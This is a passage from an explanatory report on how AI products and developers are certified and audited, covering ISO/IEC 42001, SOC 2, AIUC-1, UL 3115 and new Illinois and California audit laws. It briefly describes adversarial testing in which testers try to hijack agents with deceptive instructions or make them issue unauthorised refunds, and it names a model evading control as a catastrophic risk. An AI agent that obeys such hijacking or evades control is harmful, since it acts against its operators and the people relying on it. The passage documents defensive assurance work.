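Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, about six months before ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for auditors of AI management systems, came out. Schellman therefore did its first audit before the experience requirements described above were final. ANAB had accredited Schellman for the work, and the timing does not mean the audit was bad.

The announcement describes the certificate as independent validation of a framework for identifying and reducing risks. It says the framework includes rigorous testing to verify that systems "behave as intended". Schellman's role was to check that Anthropic has a process for such testing and follows it.

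The announcement gives neither the scope nor the expiry date, and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself. The company's help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that other companies build on, and sends users of the consumer versions to a separate article. The certificate may therefore not cover every version of Claude, which a buyer can check in its scope line. Salesforce makes this easier by naming the products in the title of its own document, *ISO 42001:2023*, which covers its AI platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.

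Schellman must have issued the certificate by 13 January 2025, and such certificates run for three years, so it should expire by about January 2028. At least one surveillance audit should have taken place by about January 2026.

Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates its entry for the certificate 21 October 2025, which is when someone created or renewed the entry. A reader could easily mistake this for the date of issue and expect the certificate to expire in October 2028, about nine months too late. The entry gives neither the scope nor the expiry date.

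In the year after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.1 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November). More models followed in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview. Schellman could not have taken any of these models into account when it issued the certificate.

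A new model does not void a management-system certificate, because the certificate covers how the company develops and releases models, and that process can stay the same from one model to the next. The specimen certificate for Calder 3, by contrast, lapses as soon as the developer retrains the model. Anthropic's certificate can last three years in a fast-moving field because it establishes little about any particular model.

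### A certificate without accreditation

Linford & Company, for example, has a page that describes the whole ISO/IEC 42001 certification process and invites companies to request an assessment. In a notice near the top, the firm states that it does not currently hold accreditation for the standard, and that until it does, "no certificate issued under this scheme is an accredited certificate".

The same notice explains that Linford does hold ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001. Accreditation applies to one standard at a time, but a buyer who sees that ANAB has accredited Linford might assume that its AI certificates have the same backing. The buyer needs to check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

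If a certificate is unaccredited, no accreditation body has confirmed that the auditors have the experience ISO/IEC 42006 requires or that the firm keeps its consulting and certification work separate. The buyer has to trust the firm or check these things itself.

### SOC 2: an accountant's report

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, not a certificate. Wisnieski (2026) points out in *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation* that only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue one. Wisnieski, who works for such a firm, was responding to software vendors who claimed their platforms could "perform" SOC 2 audits. Software can collect the evidence, but an accountant has to weigh it and sign the opinion. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's national body, sets the rules for the engagement, which is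 an examination and gives reasonable assurance.

People confused audit reports with certification before SOC 2 existed. The AICPA issued SAS 70, the predecessor of SOC 2, in 1992 so that auditors could report on suppliers whose controls might affect their customers' financial statements. It contained no list of security requirements, and the supplier chose which controls the auditor would look at. Companies still advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", which the research firm Gartner called "deceptive and harmful", according to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*. In 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report. SOC 1 covers controls that matter for financial statements, SOC 2 covers security and related matters, and SOC 3 is a public summary of SOC 2.

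SOC 2 auditors use a common set of requirements, the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination must include security. The company adds the other categories if they suit its services and its customers' needs (Tevora, *SOC 2 Updates*, 2026).

A buyer of AI services should check whether a developer's SOC 2 report covers processing integrity, the category concerned with whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. This is probably the category closest to whether a model's output can be relied on, but a developer may leave it out. A report that omits it can be entirely favourable even though the auditor never considered accuracy.

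A full SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by the company's management, a description of the system, the list of controls and, in a Type 2 report, the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor can conclude that the controls met the criteria, met them with stated reservations, or did not meet them. Having a report therefore does not mean that a company's controls met the criteria. Even a clean opinion may come with a list of *exceptions*, which are cases in which a control failed but, in the auditor's judgement, not badly enough to change the overall conclusion. This list is often the most useful part of the report.

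### Type 1 and Type 2

As Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains, a Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. That period is commonly between three months and a year.

Suppose Calder Models has a rule that two engineers must approve any change to its live model. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would confirm that the rule existed on 30 September 2026 and that the release software was set up to enforce it. For a Type 2 report covering the year to that date, the auditor would also check a sample of the year's changes for two approvals each. If an engineer had bypassed the rule in March, the Type 1 report would not show it, but the Type 2 auditor might find it.

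The auditor's finding that a control "operated effectively" is a judgement from a sample, which can miss a good deal. If the auditor checked 25 changes at random and found two approvals on every one, the true share of changes without two approvals could still be as high as 11 per cent, by the calculation used for the specimen certificate. The auditor also has other evidence, such as the settings of the release software, which lowers the risk.

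A Type 1 report is quicker and cheaper to get than a Type 2, so a young company often gets one first when a customer wants a report soon. Large customers usually insist on Type 2. ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that regulators do not require a SOC 2 report but that it is effectively mandatory for software companies that sell to large American firms.

### Why a SOC 2 report has no expiry date

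A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, because the auditor's opinion concerns the past. If the controls worked from October 2025 to September 2026, that will still be true in 2030, but the report doesn't cover October 2026 or later.

By convention, most customers treat a SOC 2 report as current for about a year after the end of the period it covers, so companies tend to repeat the examination every year. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, said on the data law podcast *We Get Privacy* that his own firm gets a SOC 2 report from a competitor every year.

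Annual reports still leave gaps. Calder Models' audit period ends on 30 September 2026, and the auditor might deliver the report in November. If the bank reviews all its suppliers as of 31 December, the report doesn't cover the last three months. Calder Models then sends a *bridge letter*, or gap letter, stating that its controls have not materially changed since 30 September or describing what has changed.

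The company's management signs the bridge letter, without the auditor's involvement. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is a first-party statement, but it usually arrives in the same email as the auditor's report, so readers may give it some of the same authority. Bridge letters customarily cover about three months. A letter that covers nine suggests that the next report is late, and the buyer should ask why. Even three months is a long time for an AI developer. Calder Models could replace its model, filters and hosting in that period, and the bank would depend on the company's own view of which changes were "material".

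### Who may read the report

SOC 2 reports are restricted documents, addressed to the company and to others who know enough about the system to understand them, mainly customers, business partners and regulators. Serious prospective customers can normally get a copy after signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic handles requests through its Trust Portal.

There are good reasons to restrict who can read a SOC 2 report. A detailed account of a company's defences and their failures would be useful to an attacker, and an outsider could easily misjudge a minor exception. But journalists, researchers and members of the public who use an AI product cannot check what the company's "SOC 2 compliant" badge stands for. Anyone can read a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's conclusion but omits the description of the tests and their results.

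### How far SOC 2 covers AI

SOC 2 auditors still use the 2017 criteria, with explanatory notes that the AICPA revised in 2022, according to Tevora. The criteria predate most of the AI products that auditors now examine, but they are broad enough to apply to AI companies. A requirement to restrict access to sensitive assets can cover a model's weights as well as a customer database, and a requirement to manage changes can cover a new model version. However, the criteria do not require auditors to look for weaknesses specific to AI, such as an assistant's vulnerability to being hijacked by hidden text on a web page it reads.

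The explanatory notes, called *points of focus*, are examples of what a control might address, not requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every one, and that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. The company also decides which systems the report covers and picks the auditor, which Zeltser regards as the main structural weakness of SOC 2. The company may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report.

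As a result, two AI companies can hold equally clean reports on different controls. Suppose Calder Models and a fictional rival, Tarn AI, both sell customer-service assistants. Calder Models' audit covers the model, the logs of customers' conversations and the tools the assistant can operate, and its controls include regular attempts to trick the assistant into revealing other people's data. Tarn AI's audit covers only its website, staff accounts and customer database. Both auditors find that the controls met the security criteria. If a purchasing department asks whether each company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, both can say yes. The department would have to read the system descriptions to learn that Tarn AI's auditor never examined the assistant.

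Zeltser sees an incentive to produce reports like Tarn AI's. Companies tend to favour controls that yield good evidence, and auditors who work fast and keep clients happy win repeat business. Compliance software from firms such as Vanta and Drata has also made SOC 2 reports easier for start-ups to get, and many now seek one to tick a box in a customer's questionnaire. The AICPA has responded by listing common faults in examinations and having peer reviewers look at audit firms' SOC work. That should improve the weakest audits, but it would not have helped the bank with Tarn AI, because Tarn AI's auditor broke no rule.

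### The AICPA's revision

The AICPA published a draft of new criteria on 28 October 2026, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft includes points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning (the corruption of training data), training data management and the risks of automated decisions. The draft also covers the disclosure of AI-generated output and prompt manipulation, which Calder Models tests for in the example. Other changes would merge overlapping criteria and make reports easier to read.

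The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them sooner. If a company's first engagement under the new criteria covers all of 2028, its customers will probably not see a report until early 2029.

The new AI material may also be weaker than it sounds. Umesh describes it as points of focus. If these keep their present status, a company could still leave some out as long as its controls met the broader criterion. Tarn AI could also keep excluding its assistant from the system under examination. The change would still give auditors a shared list of questions to ask about AI, and a customer could ask the company to explain any point it skipped.

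A second draft, which the AICPA issued in November, may do more about the problem of scope. It would update the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The current criteria date from 2018. A rule that made Tarn AI say plainly that its report excluded the assistant would probably help the bank more than another point of focus.

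Auditors will have to adapt too. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session for companies, covers how an examination should deal with a model's reliability, bias and explainability, and what skills the audit team needs. It also covers companies that use AI to operate their own controls, for example to decide which security alerts a person sees. An accounting software company that uses AI this way could face some of the same questions as Calder Models, even if its product contains no AI.

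Companies that do not want to wait can add other requirements to a SOC 2 examination, in what auditors call a "SOC 2+" report. The agenda of the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025) included the risks of such reports for auditors and readers. One obvious risk is that readers will not know how demanding the extra criteria are. The AICPA applied the idea to AI in October 2026, when it launched a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

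## Certificates for AI products that are retested every quarter

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide audits, certificates and insurance for agents (Fortune, 2025). An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder needs new tests at least every three months, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor returns about once a year.

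### What the standard requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most resemble what ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 auditors already look for, such as a written policy, a named person in charge or a log.

Six of the requirements call for outside specialists to test the agent every quarter. The testers try to hijack the agent with deceptive instructions, provoke harmful answers, draw it off topic, and make it invent facts or misuse its tools. They also test for any other risks on the company's own list.

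AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), uses the example of an AI agent issuing an unauthorised refund to show how an audit combines documents with tests. The company being audited shows the auditor that its settings restrict the agent to approved payment tools, that transactions have a limit and that it logs every tool call. Testers then try to make the agent act without authority or read restricted data. The audit report records what counted as acceptable, what the testers found and how the company fixed any problems.

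In this example, human approval of sensitive payments is a supplementary control that the company may choose to add, so a certified agent can pay out refunds without anyone approving them. Some whole requirements are optional too, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review and on letting users stop the agent. A buyer who cares about these needs to read the audit report, because the badge on the supplier's website is the same whether or not the supplier has them in place.

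### From scoping to renewal

Pellow, a fictional company, sells a customer-service agent that runs on Calder 3, the model in the specimen certificate. The table shows its first year. The dates are invented, and the steps come mainly from Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) and Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, both written by firms that do the audits.

| Step | Date in the example | Who does it | What happens |
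|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 12–16 January 2026 | Pellow, with the assessors | They agree which agent, tools and data the assessment will cover |
| Gap review | 19–30 January | AIUC | Its staff compare Pellow's policies and safeguards with the standard |
| Repairs | 2–13 February | Pellow, with AIUC's help | Pellow updates its policies and adds missing safeguards |
| Adversarial testing | 16–20 February | AIUC | It runs attack scenarios against the agent, and Pellow fixes the weaknesses they expose |
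| Audit | 23–27 February | An outside audit firm | Auditors examine code, settings and logs, then issue their report |
| Certificate | 2 March | AIUC | It reviews the assessment and issues the certificate |
| Quarterly tests | By 2 June, 2 September and 2 December | AIUC | It tests the agent again |
| Renewal | By 2 March 2027 | AIUC and the audit firm | They reassess the agent for a new certificate |

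The audit firm is therefore responsible for the report, and AIUC for the tests and the certificate. Schellman says AIUC's team does the early work of reviewing and fixing gaps, whereas Sensiba says its own auditors work with the client to identify them.

Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC's website also gives a figure of five to ten weeks. Calder Models, the example in the previous section, took about five months to get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An AIUC-1 assessment is narrower because it covers only one product.

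### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits the firms that audit against its standard. Its submission refers to "AIUC-1-accredited external auditors", and Sensiba (2026) calls AIUC "the accrediting body" in announcing its own accreditation. Sensiba received provisional status in the summer of 2026. It then audited Cresta, a maker of customer service AI, while AIUC observed, and gained full status by November.

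Schellman's accreditation from ANAB, the American accreditation body, does not cover its AIUC-1 audits. Readers may think it does because Schellman (2026) announces that it is the first firm to audit against AIUC-1 and mentions in the same announcement that it was the first certification body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC wrote the standard and also approves the auditors, and nobody outside AIUC confirms that its approval process is strict. For accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, an accreditation body that neither wrote the standard nor issues the certificates provides that outside check. AIUC's process may still be careful, and watching a firm carry out a real audit is a sensible check.

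### Missed and failed quarterly tests

Sources also differ on whether the certificate depends on the quarterly tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells a customer-service agent, summarises AIUC's website and treats quarterly testing as a condition of keeping the certificate valid. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

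AIUC's text supports Fin on missed tests. The standard requires a test every three months, so a company that skips one no longer meets the standard named on its certificate.

The requirements set no general pass mark for the tests. They call for the company to record the results, fix the problems and track how long the fixes take, so a bad result does not in itself breach the standard, but ignoring it would. AIUC publishes its re-certification terms separately, and a buyer who needs to know how long a certificate holder may leave a serious fault unrepaired can ask AIUC about them.

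Zeltser's remark is still a useful warning about the certificate. If Pellow's agent did badly in September, the certificate Pellow showed customers in October would look exactly as it did in March. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

Buyers should also check which release of the standard the assessors used. By February 2027, AIUC could have revised the standard several times since the release used for Pellow's certificate.

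### What the known certificates cover

The companies that have announced AIUC-1 certificates mostly sell agents for business use. KPMG (2026) names Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable among the holders. KPMG's own certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed. Fieldguide obtained one for its Field Agents, which help accountants with audits (Fieldguide, 2026). *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported one in November for a platform that handles companies' financial operations.

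None of these is a certificate for a foundation model. AIUC-1 applies to a specific agent system, meaning the model and its instructions, tools, permissions and human checks. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the finished system has adequate controls.

ElevenLabs and Recraft come closest, since both are known for generating media rather than for office agents. ElevenLabs produces synthetic speech, but its certificate concerns the voice agents that customers deploy. Recraft (2025), an image-generation company, describes AIUC-1 as a standard for testing how AI behaves in production, so the finding would still concern Recraft's service as customers use it.

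In the assessment, the developer of the underlying model is mainly a supplier. The certificate holder must check how that supplier handles data and security, and may rely on its protections against copyright infringement. The holder must also "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This wording seems to let Pellow describe the safeguards that Calder Models built, without building its own. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, and suggests that buyers look at the specific testing behind them.

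The amount of testing also varies. AIUC put ElevenLabs' agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to its *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), while KPMG's platform underwent more than 900 tests. KPMG told CFO Dive that the testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities, so they may have found minor ones. Even if the agent had passed all 900 tests, the calculation used for the specimen certificate could not rule out a failure rate of about one in 300. With 5,000 clean results, the figure would be about one in 1,700. Both sets of tests also covered several risks, so there is less evidence on any single risk.

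### When the model underneath changes

An agent company may replace its foundation model several times while a certificate is valid. AIUC-1 requires formal approval for each change of model. The company must name the person who approves it, test the new version internally before release and keep the records. The same rules apply to changes to the agent's main instructions or guardrails, and to any other change that shifts its test results by around 10 per cent.

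These are internal steps. Suppose AIUC tests Pellow's agent on 1 June and Pellow switches from Calder 3 to Calder 4 on 10 June. Pellow's own staff test and approve the switch, but the next outside test need not happen until 1 September. For almost 12 weeks, customers would use a certified agent running on a model that no outsider had tested in that role.

The gap matters because a newer model can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6 Astra was in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. An agent that was safe with the older model might need tighter permissions with the newer one. Pellow's internal tests might reveal this if its staff tested for it.

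Calder Models might also adjust Calder 3 without telling its customers. Pellow would then have no reason to start its approval process, and the quarterly test would be the first outside check. This is a good reason to test on a fixed schedule as well as after known changes.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a longer list of changes after which a bank should reassess an agent. It includes a new model version or provider, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), different safety settings, new tools, wider permissions, a new group of customers and a serious incident. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This was advice to regulators, not a rule of AIUC-1. A bank that bought Pellow's agent could still use its contract to require Pellow to report any of these changes.

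The bank would need its own assessment anyway. Pellow's certificate covers the agent as AIUC and the auditors saw it, but the bank might connect it to a different payment system and give it larger refund limits. AIUC accepts this and proposed wording under which a supplier's certificates may inform a bank's checks but don't show that a particular use has suitable settings and controls.

### The joint offering with the accountants

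The combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that the AICPA and AIUC announced on 19 October 2026 is in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. Bramwell writes that the partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

Each half fills gaps in the other. An AIUC-1 assessment must cover an agent, whereas Tarn AI, the fictional rival in the previous section, could leave its assistant out of its SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 deliberately includes little about ordinary company security because AIUC expects standards such as SOC 2 to cover it. Customers who now ask for both could request one package.

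The combined document will need careful reading because the SOC 2 opinion covers a past period, while the AIUC-1 certificate covers the time after it is issued. If the cover shows only one date, readers may apply it to both parts. The AICPA's involvement might also bring more outside supervision, since its peer reviewers already examine audit firms' SOC work. Whether they will also examine the AIUC-1 part is probably the most important detail to settle before the full launch.

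### One company in several roles

Zeltser's main concern about AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and each client chooses its own auditor from AIUC's list. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated.

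AIUC's help before the audit adds to the problem. Its staff identify a client's gaps, help to close them and then test the result. ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from advising its certification clients in this way, but it doesn't apply to AIUC-1. Schellman states that it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant, but that statement doesn't cover AIUC.

The outside auditors examine production code, settings and logs, so AIUC cannot simply invent a client's controls. But they do not run the adversarial tests, which are the part of AIUC-1 that other certificates lack. An audit firm that wanted to challenge AIUC's testing would be challenging its own accreditor.

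AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This would be a strong argument if AIUC paid the claims itself. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that a partner insurer carries the policies and that AIUC earns a commission on them, plus a further commission that depends on results. AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs also states that "leading insurers" provide the cover.

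The insurer stands to lose far more than AIUC. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer collects $1 million in premiums on certified agents and pays AIUC 15 per cent, with another 5 per cent if claims stay low. If an agent then makes a mistake that costs $10 million, the insurer pays all of it and AIUC loses a bonus of $50,000. Any arrangement of this type leaves AIUC with a small share of the loss. The risk of the insurer ending the partnership is probably a greater deterrent for AIUC.

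The argument also applies only where there is an insurance policy. AIUC certified Recraft in December 2025, about seven weeks before ElevenLabs became the first company with live AIUC-1-backed insurance, so a lax test of Recraft's product could not have led to an insurance loss at that time. Even with a policy, many failures never lead to a claim. If an agent gives slightly biased answers to thousands of people, or leaks data and nobody notices, the insurer pays nothing.

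The founders' reply would be more persuasive if it relied on the insurers, who bear the losses and can demand to see the test results. Insurers have good reason to drop a certificate that doesn't predict claims. But they can also protect themselves with higher prices, low limits and exclusions, none of which makes the tests stricter. It will take some years of claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

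There is no public evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The announcements don't show that its testing is rigorous, because companies announce only successes and can fix faults before the final report. Zeltser still regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". An outside accreditation body would address part of the criticism without AIUC having to give up any business.

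### UL 3115

UL Solutions also certifies AI products, but on a slower schedule. It published its criteria, UL 3115, on 31 October 2025 as an "outline of investigation", a document that guides its testing and certification. The criteria cover products ranging from circuit breakers with AI-based safety functions to object-recognition systems. UL Solutions also lists customer-service applications that run on large language models, so Pellow could in principle seek either certificate.

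AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates in AI, reports that a UL 3115 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year, and that UL can suspend it without notice if the product changes. UL's Robert Slone confirmed part of this in an interview published by UL Solutions, saying that a certificate covers a specific version and use case at a particular time, and that surveillance and recertification are key. The three-year term is a secondhand figure, so a buyer should check it against the certificate or UL's service terms.

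A yearly visit may suit a building controller whose software rarely changes, but it suits Pellow's agent less well unless UL learns promptly of each new model and reassesses the product. UL Solutions also writes its own criteria, tests against them and issues the certificate, so some of the criticism of AIUC applies to it too. It has tested products for much longer than AIUC, but mostly products that do not change after they leave the factory.

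## Audits and certificates required by law or promised to governments

Developers obtain the certificates and reports described so far mostly because customers want them. Governments have begun to ask for outside audits as well. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The EU's AI Act provides for certificates with expiry dates, but these are for AI systems with particular uses, not for foundation models.

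### The yearly audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client guide from the law firm DLA Piper.

The audit duty applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Few companies meet both conditions. Pellow, a fictional company that sells an agent running on another company's model, does not.

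The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. Suppose Calder Models has trained a large enough model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. It qualifies on 1 January 2029, because the test uses the previous year's revenue, and it must engage an auditor every year from 1 April 2029.

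The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act, which deals mainly with the company's *frontier AI framework*, a published document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

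The developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, chooses its own safeguards, and must then follow both. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company with lax thresholds can therefore pass the audit. But the framework must cover ten named topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, and a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law.

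The audited section also requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the statute requires a narrower audit. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company that reported a serious incident a month late, unless the company's own framework had promised prompt reporting.

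### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. Such limits are understandable for documents about weapons or model weights, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to show a colleague how they reached a conclusion. The access rule covers materials and does not require the auditor to test a model.

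In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where there are deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have the authority they need. The report also lists the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the results.

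Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The public learns much more from these documents than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 badge. The developer redacts the report itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

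State officials may see only the redacted report that the public sees. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain it sometimes, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the evidence for one might be in the redacted parts.

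The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the model, while DLA Piper takes it to mean the period in which the company deploys any frontier model. On DLA Piper's reading, a company that always has a frontier model on the market could never throw a report away.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a compliant report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest companies the Act covers, which have $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so such an audit could cost more than the fine for skipping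 it. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, at least for companies that sell to banks and governments.

### Who may do the Illinois audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Audits must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

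The Illinois Act does not create a licence, register or approved list of auditors, and it does not appoint a body to check auditors' competence before they start work. It also does not specify which auditing standards they must follow. Accountants have well-established standards for financial statements, but there is no equivalent for frontier AI. An accounting firm that hires a few model specialists might qualify as an auditor, and so might a testing organisation that learns audit procedure, but their reports would probably be very different.

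The Act does not define a financial interest either. Shares in the developer would obviously count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract would. If a firm helped Calder Models write its framework in 2027 and then bid for the 2028 audit, nothing in the text would expressly bar the firm. However, most accountants would regard auditing their own work as a breach of good practice, so the requirement to follow best practices might exclude it.

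Federal opposition could also affect the audits before they begin. Illinois passed the Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against an earlier Colorado AI law in April 2026. An agreed court order has temporarily stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement. The Colorado laws deal with automated decisions about people and do not directly affect Illinois, but a similar lawsuit there would not be surprising. The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal audit requirement, if one ever exists and the state designates it.

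### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit, a question Illinois left open. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some organisations as especially expert. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open the register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without being on it. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor would probably need to register to check a developer's compliance with California's own frontier AI law, which already requires a published framework, but probably not to check a company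 against ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers or an agent against AIUC-1.

To register, an auditor supplies its name, its accreditations, the laws it audits against, and a short description of its services and standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency then issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The law does not tell the agency to test the auditor's competence first, and it requires the agency to state publicly that registration is not a state endorsement. Registration is therefore much weaker evidence of competence than accreditation. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor for a violation after giving it a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision.

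The conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including a system or control that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for the subject matter at the client company in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. AIUC helps its clients close gaps and then tests the result, so it might have to separate those activities if it wanted to do covered audits.

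The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require this on a certificate, so a California report could give a bank useful information that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out. The auditor must give the report to the client, but the law does not require the client to publish it.

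Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and as meeting the rules on report contents if they also address the required subject matter. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them and reports back. This spares accounting firms from having to follow two sets of rules, but their reports may not list their gaps as clearly as the law requires of other auditors.

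### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a second status, which is voluntary, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law as signed, defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, though the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes an older version of the bill that included a new state safety commission.

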